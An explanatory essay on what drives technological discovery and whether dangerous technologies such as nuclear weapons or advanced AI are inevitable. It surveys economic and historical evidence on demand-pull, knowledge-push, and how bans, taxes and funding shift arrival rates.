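# What drives technological discovery, and whether dangerous technologies are inevitable

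## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Technological inevitability is the idea that a given technology would have been developed whatever particular people had chosen. Writers apply it to inventions as harmless as the light bulb, but it matters most for dangerous ones. If the atomic bomb was inevitable, a physicist who refused to work on it did not prevent it and gave up a say in its design. If it was not, refusals, treaties and funding decisions might have prevented it, or at least delayed it or changed its form. People now ask whether advanced artificial intelligence is inevitable too.

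Whether a technology is inevitable depends on what drives discovery, and scholars have proposed several drivers. On the demand-pull view, expected buyers and profits determine which technologies people develop and how fast, so a technology without customers could go unbuilt for a long time. On the supply-push view (also called technology-push), new knowledge, often sought for its own sake, determines which technologies appear, so there are few ways to avoid a technology other than not doing the science. Rivalry between states or firms can turn into an arms race, in which each side develops a capability because it believes the other is doing so or will. A side that would rather not develop the capability may then feel that it has to.

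The remaining driver is path dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. It can end in lock-in, where one option stays dominant because switching would not be worthwhile for any single adopter. If technology mostly develops this way, an early intervention could change far more than a late one.

### Fact, date and form

Someone who calls the telephone inevitable might mean that it would have appeared eventually, that it would have appeared in about the 1870s, or that it would have worked much as Alexander Graham Bell's did. These are claims about whether a technology appears, when it appears and what form it takes, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

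Careful thinkers on the subject tend to accept some of these claims and reject others. In *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that a technology's arrival and rough date are fixed, but its form is not. He notes that two historians counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and concludes that an electric incandescent bulb had to appear in roughly that period, though not one with a filament of carbonized bamboo. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022), the economist Matt Clancy suspects that major technological paradigms would eventually appear in any rerun of history, but that policy can greatly affect their timing, sequence and details. The two therefore disagree mainly about the date, which may matter most for a weapon, since an atomic bomb that arrived in 1955 would have been too late for use in the Second World War.

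The form a technology takes can matter just as much. The blog post *Technological inevitability* (2008) describes how the historian Thomas Hughes showed that the same basic discoveries about electric power could have led to several different sets of machines. Kelly writes that during the Second World War six teams in four countries, working in isolation or secrecy, each derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. The teams wrote the formula in different ways and attached different importance to it. Only two built it into their experiments, and one of those two went on to produce a bomb.

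### Technological determinism

The broadest inevitability claim is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic, largely independent of what people choose. A classic defence is the economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), which distinguishes two ideas that often appear together. The first is that the machines of an age shape its social order, and on this Heilbroner settled for what he called, after William James, a "soft determinism". The second, the one that bears on inevitability, is that technologies follow one another in a fixed sequence, so that every society must have the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power.

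Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed sequence: different inventors often come up with the same thing at the same time, technology advances mostly in small steps, and experts can predict its general direction decades ahead. He also argued that a sequence should exist because people can only apply the knowledge they have and can only build what their industries can make. For example, James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood their steam engine well enough but struggled to get a piston to fit its cylinder.

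These constraints explain why the steam-mill could not precede the hand-mill, but they do not show that it had to follow, since something else has to lead people to build it. Heilbroner partly concedes this. He claims a determinate sequence only for societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology", and he disclaims any timetable. His thesis is therefore about the order of technologies, and it explains little about a society that can see the next step and decides against it.

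### Inevitable given what?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, framed the objection to determinism in terms of probability. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), he argues that a technology depends on three things, none of which is automatic. People must learn the relevant regularities of nature, someone must turn that knowledge into a technique (instructions for making or doing something), and a society must then select that technique from those on offer. The Nobel Prize's background paper, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), calls the first kind of knowledge propositional (why something works) and the second prescriptive (the recipe or drawing). It adds that established interests often resist a new technique because it threatens their privileges.

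It follows that to call a technology inevitable says little until one adds what is being taken as given. Write K for the existence of the underlying knowledge and T for the appearance of the technique. Then

P(T) = P(T given K) × P(K) + P(T given no K) × P(no K).

The last term covers techniques that people stumble on without understanding them, such as the use of cinchona bark against malaria. It is close to zero for complicated technologies, because nobody would build a generator by accident without knowing about electricity. The chance that such a technology is developed is therefore roughly the chance that the necessary knowledge is discovered multiplied by the chance that someone then uses it to build the technology, so it is small if either of those chances is small.

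Mokyr uses this to limit what multiple discovery can prove. Determinists rely heavily on cases where two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. But those people usually share the same background knowledge, so such cases show that P(T given K) was high, not that P(K) was. Mokyr's main example is the European discovery of America. Given fifteenth-century ships and navigation, someone would eventually have made the crossing, and Mokyr thinks the discovery itself was inevitable "as opposed to its precise timing". Given only the seamanship of the ancient Greeks, it was much less likely. The starting point matters even when each step is likely, because a chain of ten steps, each with a 95% chance given the one before, has only about a 60% chance of being completed.

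Whether a technology seems inevitable depends on the starting point, as the telegraph shows. Mokyr judges that the electromagnetic telegraph was close to inevitable once Hans Christian Oersted had found that an electric current deflects a compass needle. Without that finding, inventors might have built a telegraph that used the chemical effects of current. Without batteries either, Europe might have kept the semaphore, a chain of signalling stations already used in France. Some form of fast long-distance messaging was therefore much more likely than the electric telegraph in particular.

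Anaesthesia is evidence against the view that inventions arrive as soon as they are needed and feasible. Chemists first made ether in 1540. Humphry Davy suggested in 1799 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, and an anonymous note of 1818 mentioned ether's anaesthetic properties, but no surgeon operated with ether until 1842. The need was obvious and severe throughout, and the chemistry was available. Mokyr thinks the technique could have come a century earlier.

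Mokyr's boldest conclusion is that without the West humanity would "probably never have seen digital computers, antibiotics, or nuclear reactors". This is hard to assess because, as he notes, such probabilities mean nothing without a time period, and he then sets the issue aside. His strongest source of contingency, the Scientific Revolution, also doesn't help anyone who faces a decision now. Modern science exists and has spread across the world, so for present technologies much of K is already settled. Whether anyone turns that knowledge into a technique, and whether societies adopt it, is still open.

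### The completion conjecture

Unlike Mokyr, who sets time aside, the philosopher Nick Bostrom allows unlimited time in his technological completion conjecture (*The Future of Humanity*, 2009). Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How one pours determines where the piles grow first, but the box will fill if one keeps pouring.

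The conjecture is about capabilities, so it is weaker than it may first sound. It leaves open which machine will provide a capability and when, and Bostrom says explicitly that having a capability does not mean using it. He also allows that the Industrial Revolution might have happened at a very different time and place, or not at all. Even if the conjecture is true, the order in which technologies arrive may determine how things turn out.

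The conjecture does make a strong claim about whether a technology will arrive, though, because its condition concerns research in general. Neglecting one line of work does not satisfy the exception, since progress elsewhere brings better instruments and understanding, until the neglected route becomes so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though other research continues. Anyone who hopes to prevent a dangerous technology permanently without halting science is relying on the second possibility. Bostrom offers a conjecture rather than a proof that this is impossible, and he invites readers to look for exceptions.

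### Delay and prevention

A simple piece of arithmetic helps to keep the fact and the date apart. Call the chance per year that a technology not yet built comes into existence its arrival rate, r. If r stays constant, the chance that the technology arrives within t years is

1 − exp(−rt),

and the average wait is 1/r years. (Strictly, r is a continuous rate, so at r = 0.20 the chance within a single year is about 18%.) The rates in the table are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real technology.

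| Arrival rate per year | Average wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 years | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 100 years | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 1% | 10% |

Growth economists reason in a similar way. In the model for which Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 prize with Mokyr, firms invest in research because success could give them a temporary monopoly. More research then shortens the average time to the next innovation, according to the Nobel Prize paper. The prospect of profit therefore raises r, and new knowledge and rivalry can raise it too. Restraint lowers it. An actor shows restraint by deciding not to develop or deploy a technology that it could have pursued and had reason to want.

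Suppose that restraint cuts the rate from 0.20 to 0.05 a year. That is a large success by most standards, and it delays the average arrival by fifteen years, but the technology still has a 99% chance of arriving within a century. Prevention, as opposed to delay, requires a much lower rate. To keep the chance of arrival below 5% for a hundred years, the rate has to stay at about 0.0005, or one chance in two thousand each year, through every change of government and every fall in the cost of the work.

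A strict ban that lapses also only delays the technology. If the ban holds the rate at 0.01 per year for twenty years and the rate then returns to 0.20, the average wait rises from five years to about twenty-two.

Real rates do not stay constant. Bostrom's picture of the box suggests that the rate for a neglected technology rises slowly as everything around it improves, which makes prevention harder the longer it has to last. The rate can also fall if a cheaper substitute appears or the people who wanted the technology lose interest. A delay of fifteen years may be very valuable if it leaves time to build defences or means that a different government controls the technology. The arithmetic shows only that evidence of successful delay is not evidence that anyone could have prevented the technology.

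### The Mechanize argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, make the most forceful recent case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). They argue that what people choose now makes little difference to which technologies humanity develops, in what form or in what order, because physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course, though not necessarily the exact dates.

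1. Simultaneous discovery is normal. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same process for smelting aluminum in the same year, 1886, on different continents, and British and German engineers each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Technologies therefore tend to appear soon after they become possible.
2. Isolated societies converge. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, they found irrigation, currency, street grids, a bureaucracy and a standing army. Often, the authors infer, there is only one efficient way to solve a problem.
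3. Bans fail where a technology has no substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons offer something that nothing else does, and they spread despite international efforts. Human cloning looks like an exception, but its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive and the world has abstained for only about one generation.
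4. AI is a technology without a substitute. A machine can in principle perform any task, so a country that declines advanced AI will quickly fall far behind the others.

The authors conclude from these premises that AI agents able to fully replace human workers will come, and that tools which merely assist workers cannot remain competitive for long. They write that a company like theirs can only choose whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about. They also argue that full automation is desirable, a separate claim that would need its own defence even if every premise were true.

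Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The University of Sussex article *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* summarizes a more general objection by two of the university's researchers, who argue that power over technology sits with interests that find it convenient for technology's course to look predetermined. A commercial interest is a reason to check the essay's premises carefully, but it does not make any of them false.

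Simultaneous discovery and convergence describe what happens when people are looking for a solution. They show little about what happens when people see a technology coming and want to stop it, so the case against restraint depends almost entirely on the claim about bans and substitutes. The claim that AI will take the form of agents that replace workers also requires assuming that full replacement will beat assistance in the market. Despite their paper's title, Barnett and colleagues accept that delaying a transformative technology, or regulating its use, may be possible, but they deny that humanity can forgo one altogether. They accept that people can lower the arrival rate but doubt that anyone can hold it near zero when the rewards for building the technology are this large.

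## How market demand steers invention

The demand-pull view rests on a calculation that firms make before they pay for research. A firm invests if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost of the work. Write q for the chance, V for the value (all future profits, discounted to today's money) and C for the cost. The firm goes ahead when

qV > C.

Suppose a drug company could spend $100 million on a treatment that has a 10% chance of working. Two million people have the disease, and the company would make $400 from each of them. Success would be worth $800 million, so the expected return is $80 million and the company does not start. Then the population ages and the number of patients grows to three million. Nobody has learned anything new about the disease, but success would now be worth $1.2 billion, which raises the expected return to $120 million and makes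 the project profitable.

New knowledge can have the same effect. If a discovery had raised the chance of success to 13% while the market stayed at two million patients, the expected return would have been $104 million, which is also enough. Since either demand or supply can satisfy the inequality, only evidence can show which explains more.

Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), worked out what happens when many firms compete to own the best drug for a disease. Let π be the yearly profit from owning it, δ the average number of new drugs that a dollar of research yields, and i the interest rate. In the simplest version of their model, the arrival rate of better drugs is

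r = δπ − i,

or zero if δπ is less than i. Suppose that a new drug takes $1 billion of research on average and the interest rate is 5%. A yearly profit of $80 million then gives an arrival rate of 0.03 per year. Doubling the profit raises the rate to 0.11, and below $50 million a year nobody does any research. A technology can therefore go unbuilt for lack of customers, without a ban or a refusal, as long as the only people who might build it are working for profit.

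### Scarce inputs and plentiful ones

Firms also invent to save on what they buy. In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when an input such as labour or fuel becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation, and *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003) traces the later theory back to Hicks.

Invention sometimes favours plentiful inputs, although Hicks's argument suggests it should always save scarce ones. The number of skilled workers in the United States grew quickly from the 1970s, and new technology seems to have made them more useful. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) sets out a theory that can explain both patterns. In this theory, inventors choose between technologies that work with different inputs, and two effects influence the reward for each. The price effect makes a technology worth more when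 the goods made with it sell at high prices, which favours scarce inputs. The market-size effect makes a technology worth more when the input it works with is more abundant, which favours plentiful ones.

Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, gives the value of a new machine design in this theory as

V = βp^(1/α)Z / i,

where Z is the quantity of the raw material that the machine processes, p is the price of the finished good, i is the interest rate, β is a constant and α is a number between 0 and 1. The market-size effect works through Z and the price effect through p. They pull against each other, because more raw material means more of the finished good and so a lower price. Take α = 0.5 and let the supply of the material double. If the price of the finished good falls by 20%, the design is worth 28% more than before (2 × 0.8² = 1.28). If the price falls by 40%, the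 design is worth 28% less (2 × 0.6² = 0.72).

The elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily users switch between two inputs when their relative price changes, determines which effect is stronger. When it is below 1, the price effect is stronger and inventors concentrate on the scarce input, as Hicks expected. The market-size effect is stronger when the elasticity is above 1, and above 2, inventors develop so much for the plentiful input that its price relative to the scarce one ends up higher than before it became plentiful.

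### Schmookler and his critics

Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) made the first large statistical case for demand-pull. One of its chapters is titled "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". Schmookler compared investment by American industries with patents on the machinery they used. He found that higher investment by an industry was later followed by more patents on capital goods for that industry, as Dawid, Pellegrino and Vivarelli (2017) recount in *The Role of Demand in Fostering Product vs Process Innovation*.

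The order of events suggests that investment caused the inventions but does not prove it, because inventors often file patents well after they invent something. Before a patent appeared in the records, a supplier might already have been selling the better machine and customers might have been investing to buy it. In that case, the invention would have caused the demand.

In 1982 the economist F. M. Scherer repeated the exercise and confirmed the link between invention and demand, with demand measured by how much customers were investing. The statistical fit improved greatly when Scherer also accounted for the type of technology, since some fields, such as electronics, offer more technological opportunity than others.

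Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, attacked the research that had followed Schmookler, mainly for confusing demand with need. Demand is what people will pay for at a given price, whereas human needs are almost unlimited. The need for a malaria cure, for example, is enormous, but most of the people who fall ill can pay very little. Many of the studies also started from successful innovations and asked what need each had met. Since every successful product meets some need, this method was almost certain to find one. Mowery and Rosenberg added that much of the evidence concerned whether products sold and spread, not how they were invented. They accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient.

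The long delay before surgeons used ether supports them. According to Dawid and colleagues, most scholars since the 1980s have treated demand and knowledge as complements. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish how strongly each one influences invention.

### Changes in demand that inventors did not cause

To measure the effect of demand, researchers need a change in demand that did not come from the technology itself. Acemoglu and Linn found one in the baby boom. They held fixed how much people of each age spend on each type of drug, then calculated how the market for each type should have changed over about 30 years as the American population aged. As the boomers moved into middle age, fewer new drugs appeared for conditions of the young and more appeared for those of the middle-aged.

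Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, the increase was 4% to 6%. These percentages are large because the potential market counts only people and their incomes. When it grows by 1%, actual spending grows by about 4%, so the number of new drugs rises roughly in proportion to sales. The results held up when Acemoglu and Linn controlled for advances in biotechnology and other supply-side changes. They caution that the extra drugs may be less valuable than the average one.

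Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examined how three changes in American policy affected the development of new vaccines. In 1986 the government protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects, in 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay for flu vaccination. Officials wanted more people to take existing vaccines, but the policies also made it more profitable to develop new ones. Finkelstein compared the six affected diseases with similar diseases that were not affected, and found that clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about six cents of extra yearly investment.

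Demand steers firms toward revenue, which can be a poor guide to an invention's value to society. Finkelstein estimates that for most of the diseases, the additional research was socially wasteful because companies were mainly trying to take customers from each other. In one case, though, the benefits of the new research exceeded those of the extra vaccinations that the policy was meant to produce.

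The price of inputs such as energy appears to influence what people invent. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that included the oil crises. Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Across 11 energy technologies, a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased their share of all patents by about 3.5%, and more than half of the effect came within five years.

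Higher energy prices also redirected work on familiar products. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold at the department store Sears became much cheaper but not much more efficient. Over the next decade, after energy prices had risen, its cost hardly changed but its efficiency improved a great deal. In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) estimate that higher energy prices caused between a quarter and a half of the efficiency gains in the appliances they studied. A sizeable part of the rest seems to have happened regardless of prices or regulation.

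The American Civil War provides the cleanest test, because British inventors did not cause it and could not easily have foreseen it. In 1860 Britain's cotton mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the southern United States and 17% from India. The Union navy then blockaded the southern ports, and the mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had small seeds that clung to the fibre. Hanlon identified the three types of machine that mattered most for these problems (gins, openers and one kind of carding machine) and compared them with 19 other types used to prepare and spin cotton. The three types' share of the patents rose from 4–6% before the war to above 15% during it.

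Inventors' efforts also reduced waste. Hanlon calculates that mills wasted 19–30% less Indian cotton in 1868 than in 1862. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when it was suddenly the more plentiful of the two. Its relative price then returned to its pre-war level, while Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, for which hardly anyone designed new machines, stayed relatively cheap. This fits the version of Acemoglu's theory in which the elasticity of substitution is above 2, but estimates of that elasticity are too imprecise to confirm that it is.

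The cotton and energy studies also show that demand can speed up work on existing opportunities but does not guarantee new ones. By 1867 the share of patents for the three cotton machines had fallen back to 6%, although Britain kept importing large amounts of Indian cotton into the mid-1870s. Most kinds of energy patents peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the energy pattern to diminishing returns, since inventors make the easier improvements first and later ones cost more. The same could be true of the cotton machines, though mill owners may also have expected American supplies to return.

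### Improvements and first breakthroughs

In each of these cases, inventors already knew roughly what they were trying to make. Cotton gins, air conditioners and flu vaccines all existed, and a company could estimate how well a better version would sell. The evidence that demand produces the underlying breakthroughs is much weaker.

Finkelstein found no sign that the vaccine policies increased animal testing or patent filings, the stages closest to basic research. The data for those stages were poor, so an effect could have gone unnoticed. But Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research* (2021), also found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research. They studied the decade after Medicare Part D enlarged the American drug market by covering older people's prescriptions.

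Wind power is a harder case for the demand-pull view, because demand rose while important inventions became rarer. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet 2009) found that inventors filed far fewer highly cited patents, which tend to be the more important ones, just as government policy was creating a multi-billion-dollar market for wind turbines. Nemet gives three reasons. The industry had quickly settled on one design, leaving less room for radical alternatives. Investors doubted that the subsidies would last long enough to reward inventions that take years to pay off. Public research funding and presidential interest in energy were also declining. The market did pay for many small improvements, and the cost of wind power in California eventually fell about tenfold without a radical change in the basic turbine.

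When demand for a technology grows, most of the additional invention seems to come from people who already work in the field. Dugoua and Gerarden examined how individual inventors responded to natural gas prices, which affect the market for clean electricity, in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*. Most of the additional clean patents came from inventors already experienced in clean technology, and newcomers responded less.

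*Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2023) gives the most sceptical estimate of demand's importance. Hötte linked 307 American manufacturing industries by the goods they sold to each other and the patents they cited, and followed them from 1977 to 2012. Industries innovated more after the industries whose patents they built on had innovated. Growth in an industry's own market, or among its customers, had no similar effect. This does not refute the drug and cotton studies, because the baby boom and the blockade were large changes in demand with a known cause, whereas sales in Hötte's data grew for many reasons at once, some temporary. But it does suggest that ordinary growth in sales explains little of why some industries innovate more than others.

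Demand steers improvements better than basic discoveries, partly because customers cannot show how much they would pay for something nobody has imagined. A firm therefore has no good estimate of V. Without the necessary knowledge, the chance of success, q, is also close to zero. In the drug example, if q were one in a million, the market would have to be worth more than $100 trillion to justify the research. Basic discoveries also tend to benefit many people other than the discoverer, who can charge for only a small part of a discovery's value. Much basic research therefore depends on curiosity and public funding.

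Kim and Lee (2009), in *Measuring the role of technology-push and demand-pull*, modelled the market for DRAM, a common type of computer memory chip, and concluded that technology-push dominates early in a product's life and demand-pull becomes stronger later. The result depends partly on their assumption that buyers become more sensitive to price over time, but it agrees with the evidence from vaccines and wind power.

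Demand also encourages firms to develop new products, not just to make old ones cheaper. Dawid and colleagues found that past sales raise firms' spending on new products more than on cheaper production methods. The new products in their model are variations that compete with what the firm already sells, rather than first breakthroughs.

### Harm that the price leaves out

If demand determines how fast a technology develops, anything that changes its profitability can change how soon it arrives. This gives governments several ways to influence a dangerous technology and also explains why firms might build one.

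Buyers and sellers have a financial reason to consider only the costs they bear. Suppose the drug for three million patients is an antibiotic, and its use breeds resistant bacteria that cost other people $300 million. The company still expects $120 million from its $100 million of research, so it goes ahead. If it had to pay for the damage, success would be worth $900 million instead of $1.2 billion, and the expected return would fall to $90 million. The company would then drop the project. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. Markets therefore produce more danger than they would if firms had to pay for all the harm they caused.

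Firms also fail to collect many of the benefits of their inventions, so markets do not necessarily produce too much technology overall. Popp estimates that the median energy patent saved energy-intensive industries $14.5 million in the long run, while those industries spent about $2.25 million on research per patent. The same market can therefore neglect useful inventions and invest too heavily in harmful ones. A risky technology with large benefits that its developers are not paid for could receive too little investment or too much.

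Taxes are the most direct way to make prices reflect harm. *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, covers a study in which a 10% rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10% and reduced dirty innovation by 6%. A fuel tax should have a similar effect, at least if firms expect it to last. The study is also evidence that inventors move towards substitutes as the old option becomes less attractive.

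Inventors' work on safety depends on what a government charges for, as well as how much it charges. Before 1990, American rules required most new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust gas. Popp describes how inventors made the scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at cleaning, because a plant gained nothing by going above 90%. The Clean Air Act of 1990 then led to a system of tradable pollution permits, which meant plants saved money on every additional ton they removed. Innovation in scrubbers fell overall, but the new designs cleaned better, and in 1995 plants installed 11 units that removed at least 95%.

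In Finkelstein's vaccine study, clinical trials increased for vaccines against whooping cough and against diphtheria and tetanus after the government protected manufacturers from lawsuits, though not noticeably for the other childhood vaccines covered. This is some evidence that less liability can attract research, and if so, more liability should discourage it. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest as a deterrent for the technologies that could do the most damage. If a company worth $2 billion makes a product with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected harm is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is at most $20 million.

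A ban removes customers only where it applies. If a country with 40% of the patients banned the drug in the example, 1.8 million patients would remain, the expected return would fall to $72 million, and research would stop everywhere. If there were six million patients worldwide, the expected return after the same ban would be $144 million, and the company would continue. Inventors look abroad for customers. *Does foreign environmental policy influence domestic innovation?* reports that non-residents filed 44% of the world's patent applications in 2008. A national ban can end a marginal project but may hardly affect a very profitable one, which is partly why Barnett and colleagues doubt that bans can stop advanced AI.

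Weapons are different because the buyer is usually a government and wants the capacity to do harm. Evidence that a weapon would be more destructive may increase demand for it. Taxes and lawsuits do little to restrain such a buyer because it sets the taxes and writes the laws.

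## How curiosity and new knowledge open possibilities

A government can buy only weapons that somebody can work out how to make, however much it is willing to pay. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluating Defense Department Research* (1990) gives the example of the Moon landing, which as the goal of a research programme was plausible in 1960, overly ambitious in 1950 and "hare-brained" in 1940. On the supply-push view, the growth of knowledge determines what can be made at a given time, and much of that knowledge comes from people who were not trying to make anything.

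Radio is the standard example of undirected research revealing a regularity of nature that inventors then turn into a technique and a device. In 1865 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published equations implying that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through space as waves. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves in the late 1880s, with no product in mind. Guglielmo Marconi and others then worked out how to send signals with them, and built and sold the equipment.

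### Flexner, Bush and the linear model

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, used this history in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, had told him that Marconi was the most useful scientific worker in the world. Flexner replied that "Marconi was inevitable" and that the real credit belonged to Maxwell and Hertz. His claim was that, given their discoveries, someone would have invented radio even without Marconi. Flexner argued more generally that most discoveries that eventually benefited humanity came from people satisfying their curiosity. He knew that science had also made warfare more destructive, but he blamed human folly for that, not the intentions of scientists. He may have been right about who was at fault, but that doesn't show how to prevent the harm.

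Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American scientific research during the Second World War, turned a similar argument into policy. His report *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and urged the government to pay for it. Federal research spending before the war was minimal and went mainly to practical work in agriculture and defence, according to *Evolution of the U.S. Research Enterprise*. Bush's report helped bring about the National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950 to fund basic research.

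Critics later attributed to Bush a "linear model" of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research, then development, then production. Their main objection is that technology often comes first. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that people improved metals and livestock for thousands of years without knowing any atomic chemistry or molecular genetics. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for a century when Sadi Carnot asked how efficient such an engine could be, and his answer helped to found thermodynamics. Engineers also go back to research when something they are building does not work as they expected.

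Replacing supply-push with demand-pull does not solve this problem. Chidamber and Kon (1993) observe in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* that, in their pure forms, both views assume a linear process between science and the market and differ only over which end drives it.

Mokyr argues that when people stumble on a technique without understanding it, their improvements soon run into diminishing returns. The better their scientific understanding of the underlying phenomenon, the more deliberately they can search for improvements and new uses.

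### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much technology depends on basic research, and they got almost opposite answers. The Defense Department examined 20 recent weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. According to *Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of specialists looked for science and technology in each system that its predecessor had lacked, then traced each advance to the people who had the idea and first tested it. They documented 710 of these advances, which they called events, all from after 1945.

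Of these 710 events, 61% aimed to meet the needs of a specific system. In *Science* in 1967, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who had helped to set up and run the project, classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. They classed only 0.3%, or about two events, as undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which existed to fund basic research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) followed five civilian innovations back to their origins, in some cases as far as the 1850s. The innovations were magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry). About 70% of the events it traced were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard to its use.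 About 20% were research towards a particular application, and about 10% were development.

The TRACES data make it possible to estimate how much the length of the look-back matters. By 30 years before an innovation, 30% of the non-mission events had already taken place. The figure was 70% by 20 years before and 85% by 10 years before. Mission-oriented research came later, with 22%, 38% and 62% complete at the same points. If all the development work happened in the final decade, which is a simplifying assumption, the same five histories would have produced these results over shorter periods:

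| Years before the innovation covered | Non-mission share of events |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 48% |
| 30 | 66% |
| No limit | 70% |

A study of the last 20 years would therefore have credited basic research with slightly less than half of the events, and a study of the last ten with little more than a third. The length of the period studied determines whether basic research appears to be the main source of these technologies or a minority contributor. It does not explain all of the disagreement, because even the ten-year figure is far above Hindsight's 9% for all science. Hindsight's events also became rarer well before the search reached its time limit, so looking back a few more years might not have added many.

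Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study counted. The Hindsight teams recorded only what was new since the previous system, which excluded any science that both generations of missile relied on. They also left out what engineers had learned from courses and handbooks, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. TRACES had the opposite bias. It covered new kinds of products and stopped at the point of innovation, so it missed the engineering that later improved them. Its researchers also had considerable freedom to decide which events to call non-mission.

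Counting events also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transistor. The transistor was one of Hindsight's few events from basic science, and many of the systems used it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself doubted that people who merely wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing quantum mechanics. It stressed that its findings were not a rejection of basic research.

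Neither percentage should be treated as a general measure of what science contributes. Kostoff (1995), in *Federal Research Impact Assessment*, notes that analysts consider such studies more anecdotal than rigorous because the choice of innovations tends to be arbitrary. An innovation's starting point is also hard to identify. In a British study of award-winning innovations that Chidamber and Kon discuss, researchers shared the same sets of facts but still disagreed about where each innovation had originated.

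The two studies are compatible, because older basic research can make a kind of device possible while directed work produces most of the improvements from one version to the next. For example, a study also covered by Chidamber and Kon followed high-fructose corn syrup over 40 years and traced it to medical research on cell metabolism. A study of only the last few years before it went on sale would have found an industry looking for a cheap substitute for sugar.

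### What public money changes

Modern researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying changes in funding that happened partly by chance. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues did this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), using grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Committees of scientists rank the applications in their own field, and the NIH's institutes for different diseases largely follow those rankings when they award grants. An application's success can depend on how strong the other applications to its committee are, so some areas of research receive more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise.

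An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies. This is good evidence that public research causes private invention, though a patented invention may never become an approved drug. It is weaker evidence that curiosity-driven research does so, because the NIH exists to improve health and much of its research would count as mission-oriented under the definition used in TRACES.

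Azoulay and colleagues also found that around half of the resulting patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. This makes it hard to prevent a dangerous technology by cutting the budget of the field it seems likely to come from. The cut would also prevent many unrelated inventions, and the dangerous one might still come from another field.

Paying scientists to work on something different is also expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how biomedical researchers responded when the NIH offered grants for specific topics. Scientists strongly preferred topics close to their earlier work, and it took a lot of money to get them to change topics even slightly. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost.

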